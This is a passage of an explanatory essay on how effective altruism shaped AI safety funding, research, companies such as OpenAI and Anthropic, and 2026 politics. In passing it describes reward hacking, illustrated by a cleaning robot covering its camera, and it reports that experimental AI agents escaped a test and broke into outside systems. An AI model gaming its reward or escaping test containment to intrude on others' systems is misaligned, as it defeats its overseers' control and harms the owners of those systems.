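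### Did utilitarian reasoning contribute?

Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and pleaded guilty to fraud, testified that Bankman-Fried called himself a utilitarian. She said he didn't believe utilitarians could justify rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal". She also said he had told her he would flip a coin that might destroy the world, as long as the world became more than twice as good if he won. Ellison was hoping for a lighter sentence, but her account of the coin flip closely matches what he had told Cowen in public.

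In the 2014 conversation with Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky, Karnofsky had already said that following whichever argument has the largest number in it gives a person "a much easier time justifying stealing money and giving it to charity". In September 2022, two months before FTX collapsed, he warned on the EA Forum that trying to maximise any one thing is dangerous. He thought effective altruists mostly avoided this danger by being more moderate than their ideas.

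There is also evidence on the other side. A few days after the bankruptcy, the journalist Kelsey Piper asked Bankman-Fried whether his talk about ethics had mostly been a front, and he said that a lot of it was. He later said he had meant only some of his public statements, such as those about regulation. Many people with no interest in moral philosophy have stolen from their customers. MacAskill condemned the fraud at once and pointed out that he had written against doing harm for a greater good. Yudkowsky had been telling readers since 2008 not to trust calculations that favoured breaking rules against such harm.

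A competent utilitarian would also have decided against the fraud, after weighing the customers' losses, the likelihood of getting caught and the damage to every cause Bankman-Fried supported. This defence of utilitarianism is only partly reassuring, because the person estimating those things is the one tempted to commit the fraud. Someone who already accepts a 49 per cent chance of losing everything will not be much deterred by a modest chance of prison.

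His willingness to take enormous risks seems to have come at least partly from expected-value reasoning, since he defended it in those terms before he had anything to excuse. The evidence that this reasoning led him to take customers' money is weaker and depends largely on Ellison's account. Ambition and carelessness could have produced the same result. A widely read EA Forum post from 14 November 2022 blamed a more ordinary problem, that effective altruists did not value good governance enough. It linked to Karnofsky's 2012 critique, in which he complained that a small charity had failed to notice someone taking a fifth of its budget.

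### Spending since the collapse

After FTX collapsed, AI safety groups again depended heavily on Open Philanthropy. Smaller funders could not have filled the gap. The Long-Term Future Fund gave small grants to individual researchers and new projects. From 2017 until it announced its closure, it made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. That is about $43,000 a grant, and the total is less than a quarter of what the Future Fund had promised within a few months. The fund replacing the Long-Term Future Fund is starting with about $1 million.

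In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would focus on helping people make the arrival of human-level AI go well, because it thought such AI might be only a few years away. For years it had ranked AI as the most pressing problem while still advising on many others. Some readers regretted losing a broad introduction to effective altruism. But students who come to the site for career advice can now easily see what its staff care about most, which was not always true in the movement's early years.

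Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, a name it said better suited an organisation working with many donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It directed more than $1 billion to all its causes that year, over 50 per cent more than in 2024, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Outsiders cannot tell exactly how much of this went to AI, because some of the grants are not public. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* could count only the published ones. It also reports that Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice as much as the year before. The figure on Longview's website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million by June 2026.

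Funding for the poor has not fallen as funding for AI has grown. In December 2025 Coefficient Giving promised $175 million for 2026 to the global health programmes that GiveWell recommends, and it has since raised this to $1 billion. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects total giving to grow by half in 2026 and by half again in 2027, according to BusinessDay's *The money is changing. Africa's institutions should be ready for it*. That would bring total giving for 2026 to about $1.5 billion, two thirds of it for GiveWell's recommendations. Coefficient describes the increase to $1 billion as a one-off, made because it expects much more charitable money for global health in the coming years, some of which may come from people who grew rich at AI companies.

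## What the tie did to AI research, companies and politics

Grants from Open Philanthropy and other donors paid for salaries, courses and conferences, which helped turn a subject debated on a few forums into an academic field. AI safety, as most of its researchers use the term, is the study of how to keep advanced AI under control and stop it from causing a catastrophe. Silva and Oduro (2026) used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences in *Whose Safety?*. Safety papers rose from 0.5 per cent of the total in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025, or from about 35 papers to nearly 1,300. ChatGPT came out in the middle of that period, so much of the growth might have happened without effective altruism.

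### AI safety as an "epistemic community"

*Building the Epistemic Community of AI Safety* (2023), a qualitative study by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, describes how the movement shaped the field. An epistemic community is a network of experts who share values, methods and a view of what to do about a problem. The study covers the community's forums, career advice, forecasts, research and prize competitions, along with the donors who pay for much of this.

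The forums, career advice and funding reinforce one another. A student can read about AI risk on LessWrong or the EA Forum, follow advice from 80,000 Hours to work on it, and win a prize or grant from a donor who reads the same forums. The student's forecast of when advanced AI will arrive may then help persuade other students.

Ahmed and colleagues worried that this would make everybody think alike. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) summarises the complaint as "ideological homogeneity", which keeps out people outside the in-group. Homogeneity affects how much weight the field's opinions deserve. If a hundred researchers put the risk from AI at 10 per cent after reading the same five essays, their agreement is little stronger evidence than a single estimate.

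The FTX Future Fund offered prizes for arguments that would change its mind about AI. The prizes rewarded disagreement, but the fund had already decided that the questions worth asking were when advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be.

A study of this kind can show that the channels exist, but it can't show how much any of them changed people's minds or that the shared belief is wrong. Bo and colleagues also report that the field has since broadened to include AI governance and the safety of whole systems rather than single models.

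The community's ideas also entered ordinary computer science. Dario Amodei, then at Google, wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) with Paul Christiano and four others. It turned the general fear of a machine with the wrong goals into five problems that programmers could work on. One was "reward hacking", in which a program gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted. A cleaning robot, for example, might cover its camera so that it sees no mess.

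A year later Christiano, Amodei and others at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method in which people compare a program's attempts at a task and the program learns to produce the kind they prefer. They meant it as a step towards safe AI. OpenAI later used the method to make ChatGPT helpful enough for a mass market, which helped the AI business at least as much as it helped safety. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*, the computer scientist Gebru (2022) accused the movement of driving a race to build harmful systems in the name of safety. This case partly supports her, although companies would presumably have found some other way to make chatbots useful.

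### The gap between safety and ethics research

AI ethics concentrates on systems already in use and on harms such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions for which nobody is accountable. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how often safety and ethics researchers work together. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. They assigned a paper to one field if all its keywords came from that field's list. Only 609 papers, or 9.5 per cent, used keywords from both lists.

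Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between two people from the same field. The fields are about equally large, so random pairing would produce roughly 50 per cent.

The separation is real, but the headline figure exaggerates it. More than half of these authors (2,328 of 4,564) had a mixed record, and the published percentages fit a calculation that leaves them out or assigns each to one side. Roytburg and Miller also stress that 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors between the fields. But when they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 52.9 per cent, so the concentration mostly reflects a few people with very many co-authors. A better sign of distance is that five steps from co-author to co-author connect 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5 per cent with random labels.

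Roytburg and Miller say that effective altruism heavily influenced the course of AI safety, but their data can't show whether it caused the gap. Engineers and social scientists seldom write papers together on any subject. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in both fields and found that technical researchers placed less value on studies of human beings and collaborated less with other disciplines. Those differences would keep the fields apart even without effective altruism.

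Critics in AI ethics also argue that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from people AI is harming now. AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on the social effects of automated decisions, points to OpenAI's grants for controlling superhuman AI, Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety and Britain's Alignment Project, which governments, companies and philanthropists fund. Silva and Oduro found that only 11 per cent of safety papers mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race.

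Part of this contrast comes from the definitions. Silva and Oduro instructed their model to classify research on discrimination as ethics and research on misuse or loss of control as safety, and to put each paper in only one category, so a paper mainly about racial bias could hardly ever count as a safety paper. Their figures still show how little the safety papers discuss who gets hurt, which is a fair criticism of a field that aims to protect everyone.

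It is harder to establish whether safety research takes resources from ethics, because that depends on what donors would otherwise have funded. Many of these donors would probably have chosen malaria prevention over studies of biased software. There is better evidence on public attention. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about AI catastrophes made people more worried about them, but no less worried about bias or misinformation. This finding may not apply to legislatures, which have limited time to consider each issue.

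### OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter in 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. He said that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind to find funding when few people took the idea seriously, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. If Altman is right, a man who spent two decades warning about superintelligence helped to create two of the companies trying to build it. (Altman was partly teasing him.)

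Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 came with a seat on the board for Holden Karnofsky. Open Philanthropy disclosed in the announcement that Karnofsky shared a house with Dario Amodei and Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy, and that he was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, and Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined it that year. Another director, Tasha McCauley, was on the British board of Effective Ventures.

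In November 2023 Toner, McCauley and two other directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, Altman was back within five days, and Toner and McCauley lost their seats. Many commentators called it an effective altruist coup. Toner and McCauley had documented connections to the movement, but the evidence suggests that they acted for other reasons. Toner later said that Altman had repeatedly withheld information from the board. A law firm that investigated for OpenAI attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust and found that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety.

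### Anthropic

Seven former OpenAI employees, led by Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) quotes former employees who say the founders thought OpenAI's leaders were not taking safety seriously and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some also mention personal conflict between Altman and Dario Amodei. Most of Anthropic's early staff came from AI safety, and many from effective altruism.

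Much of Anthropic's early money came from people connected to effective altruism. Jaan Tallinn led the company's first investment round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz also invested. Sam Bankman-Fried led the next round in 2022, with about $500 million from FTX. After FTX went bankrupt, its administrators sold those shares for about $1.3 billion.

Anthropic also set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose a growing share of the company's directors. Anthropic named five trustees in 2023. One of them, Zachary Robinson, ran Effective Ventures in the United States at the time and now runs the Centre for Effective Altruism. Another, Jason Matheny, had written the 2007 paper on asteroids and extinction, and a third was Christiano. Matheny and Christiano have since left the trust.

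People have kept moving from the movement's institutions to Anthropic. Karnofsky, now Daniela Amodei's husband, works there. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who had led research on AI at Open Philanthropy, wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith 2025) that he would help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and the document that describes that character.

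Anthropic's founders now distance themselves from effective altruism. Dario Amodei was a key figure in the movement's early days but dissociates himself from it, according to *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), an AFP report published by eNCA. Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025 that she didn't identify with the term and thought it outdated. A company looking for customers and government contracts had good reason to distance itself from the movement after FTX collapsed. But many former members without that motive do the same. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, a post on the EA Forum, says that people who used to call themselves effective altruists increasingly say only that they work on AI safety.

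Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist who is now one of the movement's fiercest critics, calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres 2026). That description was reasonable for the company's first two years, but it fits less well now that Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees and large investments from Amazon and Google, and some of its angriest opponents come from AI safety.

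Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people demonstrated outside its headquarters to demand a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI without human direction. One was Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company in September because he thought it was behaving recklessly. Anthropic says it is trying to start a "race to the top", in which it succeeds commercially by being careful and other companies have to compete on safety too, but its critics think it has only added another competitor to an ordinary race.

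### What the share sale may give away

Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each, raising about $81 billion. The table uses that price to value the gifts people now expect. The share numbers and dollar figures come from *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), which draws on the company's filing and estimates by *TechCrunch*.

| Source | Value at $83 a share | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Anthropic owns the fund and has set no timetable for spending |
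| Shares that employees have pledged | $20 billion | Most employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's gifts to match those pledges | $46 billion | One or three shares for each share pledged, depending on length of service |
| The seven founders' pledge of 80 per cent of their shares | $112 billion | Not legally binding |

The company's filing describes the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The employees' pledges and the matching gifts are firmer, and together would total about eight times the $8 billion that Coefficient Giving has directed since 2014. The value of all these pledges and gifts changes with the share price. Canelakes reports that the shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading and at $87.64 two trading days later.

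Nobody knows how much of this will go to causes that effective altruists favour. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says that the fund might make large donations to traditional nonprofits or directly pay particular groups of people, such as workers who lose out to AI. None of the fund's shares may go to lobbying or political giving. The first payments from a separate $50 million gift went to a food bank, a winter shelter and a firefighters' toy programme, all in the San Francisco area, whereas a strict follower of GiveWell would have sent that money abroad.

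Anthropic's employees may choose differently. In *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Pollard (2026) reports that GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has been preparing to grow, and that a wild animal charity has been in touch with a couple of Anthropic's staff. Moskovitz and Tuna have already moved their own shares into a nonprofit to avoid profiting personally.

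### The TESCREAL argument

Gebru and Torres offered a theory of where all this came from in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for seven movements:

- transhumanism, which wants to improve human beings through technology
- Extropianism, an optimistic Californian version of it from the 1990s
- singularitarianism, the expectation of superhuman intelligence
- cosmism, which hopes to spread minds through space
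- rationalism, meaning the LessWrong community
- effective altruism
- longtermism

Gebru and Torres trace all seven movements to the eugenicists of the early twentieth century, who wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. The two argue that transhumanists revived this aim with new technology and kept the old ideas about measuring intelligence, and that the other movements grew out of transhumanism. In their account, all seven promise a utopia, fear an apocalypse, and expect AGI to bring one or the other, so their members rush to build it first while poor and marginalised people are harmed. Gebru and Torres also argue that AGI is inherently unsafe, because engineers can't test a system that is supposed to do everything.

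The argument makes a claim about historical origins and a claim about what people believe now, and the evidence is better for the claim about origins. Yudkowsky, Hanson and Bostrom all took part in Extropian discussions in the 1990s. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and his Oxford institute spent its first years on human enhancement. The Singularity Institute was founded to bring about superhuman AI sooner.

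The historical link to eugenics is weaker but real. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society soon afterwards. In 2002 Bostrom listed among possible existential risks "dysgenic" pressures, the idea that less intelligent people might have more children, though he thought genetic engineering would overtake any such trend. Modern transhumanists mostly want individuals to choose for themselves, which is very different from sterilising people by force.

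Effective altruism also has origins outside this group of movements. GiveWell's founders came from finance, and Giving What We Can grew out of Singer's essay on famine. Neither depended on transhumanism. Bad origins wouldn't refute an argument anyway. For example, several founders of modern statistics were eugenicists, and researchers now use their methods to study racial discrimination.

The claim that the seven movements share an ideology is weaker, because people associated with them share a subject but disagree about whether to build AGI and whether the utopia it is supposed to bring is worth having. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who wrote *A Cosmist Manifesto*, ought to be near the centre of the bundle. But in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel 2026), he accuses an effective altruist network of manipulating the press to spread fear of the AGI he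 wants to build. Yudkowsky's institute wants all work on AGI to stop, while Anthropic is doing it. Tomasik thought that settling space would probably make things worse.

Published replies make similar points. In *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023), Eli Sennesh and James Hughes objected that an earlier version of the thesis treats loosely connected groups as a conspiracy and neglects the long history of transhumanism on the left. Ozy Brennan argued in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* (2024) that critics need to understand the differences among the groups, which the label hides.

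Silva and Oduro accept the thesis and apply it to race, writing that under the bundle's calculus, problems affecting only some groups, such as Black people, don't count as existential. This is true by definition, but it doesn't mean that utilitarians ignore such problems. The charities that effective altruists have funded most heavily work largely in Africa. The criticism applies much better to someone like Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. When an interviewer asked him about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he replied that once we are all extinct, other issues "cease to even matter".

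### Two opposite complaints in 2026

Critics had already accused the movement of influencing American policy. In 2023 *Politico* reported on a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers in Congress and federal agencies, with much of the backing coming from Open Philanthropy. The left-wing blog Naked Capitalism, in *"Effective Altruism" Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023), complained that the network would produce policies to suit Silicon Valley.

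By 2026 the loudest complaint was that effective altruists wanted to hold Silicon Valley back. In July OpenAI disclosed that experimental AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into outside systems. A week later about 1,300 employees of the leading American AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI development. Coxon resigned in September.

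The Trump administration, which opposes new regulation partly because it fears losing ground to China, blamed the movement. The Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" that month (Forlini and Nolan, 2026, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called the movement's ideology "dangerous". The White House wrote in a memo that the movement preferred saving "shrimp over families". David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

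Shyam Sankar, an executive at Palantir, which sells AI software to the American military, made the case at greater length in *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (Sankar 2026). He called effective altruism the "unseen force" behind talk of AI safety and compared its members to Lenin's revolutionary vanguard. The piece is a polemic, and Sankar's employer would lose from tighter rules.

The most detailed evidence for the charge is in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), published in the *Stanford Review*, a conservative student newspaper. Wang traced the people and donors behind the two nonprofits that helped organise the employees' letter. One of the nonprofits' leaders, Page Hedley, spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016 and later worked at Longview Philanthropy. Some other links are much weaker. Wang counts it against Adler that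 he worked at an institute founded by Jason Crawford, whom Wang calls an effective altruist, but Crawford is best known for wanting faster technological progress.

Wang shows that the organisers knew one another and shared some donors, but this is true of most campaigns and is poor evidence of a plan to manufacture alarm. OpenAI itself disclosed the break-in, and the organisers could not have made 1,300 employees sign. Even Goertzel, who thinks the movement stage-managed Coxon's resignation, says Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt".

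The administration's allies are right that money from this network pays for political advocacy. Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Voters can reasonably want to know that, and they might also want to know who funds the other side.

By contrast, Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has become too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future over to AI, and that humanists should take the lead instead.

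By *TechCrunch*'s estimates, every $1 on Anthropic's share price adds about $1.6 billion to the expected giving, even without counting the founders' pledge. A safety charity that hopes for some of that money has a reason not to campaign for a ban that would ruin the company. Robinson's role as one of Anthropic's first trustees is the kind of tie Williams has in mind, however carefully Robinson handled it.

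The other half of his complaint has some basis in the movement's arithmetic. Greaves and MacAskill's largest estimate of the number of future lives, 10^45, is for digital minds. If such minds count as much as ours, the total alone gives no reason to prefer human beings, and a utilitarian could think it acceptable for digital minds to replace us. But most effective altruists who work on AI are trying to prevent that, and a person can care how future machines are treated without wanting them to take over.

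Both complaints contain some truth because the movement includes people who want to stop AI companies and people who work for them. Its organisations say much the same. Robinson told AFP that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough" for people to sincerely misinterpret them, and that it should explain itself better. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, thinks it is good that effective altruism has no leader, even if this sometimes leaves its story untold. Olvera (2026), a member, writes in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* that many people in the movement, including some who work on AI safety, don't believe that AI will kill everyone.

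Robinson also said that global health has received much more money than AI for many years, and Coefficient Giving's grants support this. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the movement is only a front for AI campaigners, but it doesn't address Williams's worry about conflicts of interest, which would remain even if AI received a tenth of the money. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, another EA Forum post, proposes that the movement take on neglected questions such as the concentration of power and the welfare of AI systems. Work on the concentration of power might reassure Williams, though work on AI welfare would probably confirm his fears.

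### Concern about AI outside the movement

Forlini and Nolan report that hostility to AI seems to have grown since the administration began its attacks. Discrediting effective altruists might end the fear of AI if they had invented and sustained it, but the fear appears to extend well beyond them. In a *Politico* poll, 63 per cent of Americans said that AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. If that poll is representative, more than 160 million adults hold this view, while Giving What We Can has about 10,000 pledgers worldwide. Hardly any of those Americans can have reached it through utilitarian reasoning about future lives.

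People may answer pollsters without much thought, so the views of those who know the technology are more informative. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. Most people invited did not reply, and the organisation behind the survey has received money from Open Philanthropy, but the respondents came from the whole field, not just AI safety.

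Some of the best-known people who worry about AI risk also came to the subject by other routes. Geoffrey Hinton spent decades developing neural networks and became alarmed when they began to work better than he had expected. He has said that machines much cleverer than us are a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, a view that does not depend on any theory about the value of future people. Critics in AI ethics group him with the effective altruists partly because of this view.

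Public statements are harder to interpret. The Center for AI Safety, a research charity that has had grants from Open Philanthropy, organised a statement about the risks Anthropic was taking just before its share sale. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) say in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* that it has more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates and winners of the top prizes in computing and mathematics, but they don't say how many have any connection with effective altruism.

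The movement may still deserve much of the credit, or the blame, for drawing attention to AI risk. Nadav Brandes, a geneticist whom AFP interviewed at an effective altruism conference, was sceptical when AI became one of the movement's main causes. He now thinks that without those pioneers "nobody would still today take this issue very seriously". That is probably too strong, since chatbots and the July break-in would have alarmed many people anyway. But by then the research groups, arguments and campaigners were already there, and most had come from this small community. Funding is also still concentrated. A senator looking for an independent expert on AI risk may easily choose someone whose salary has come from Moskovitz, even though most of the senator's worried constituents have never heard of him.
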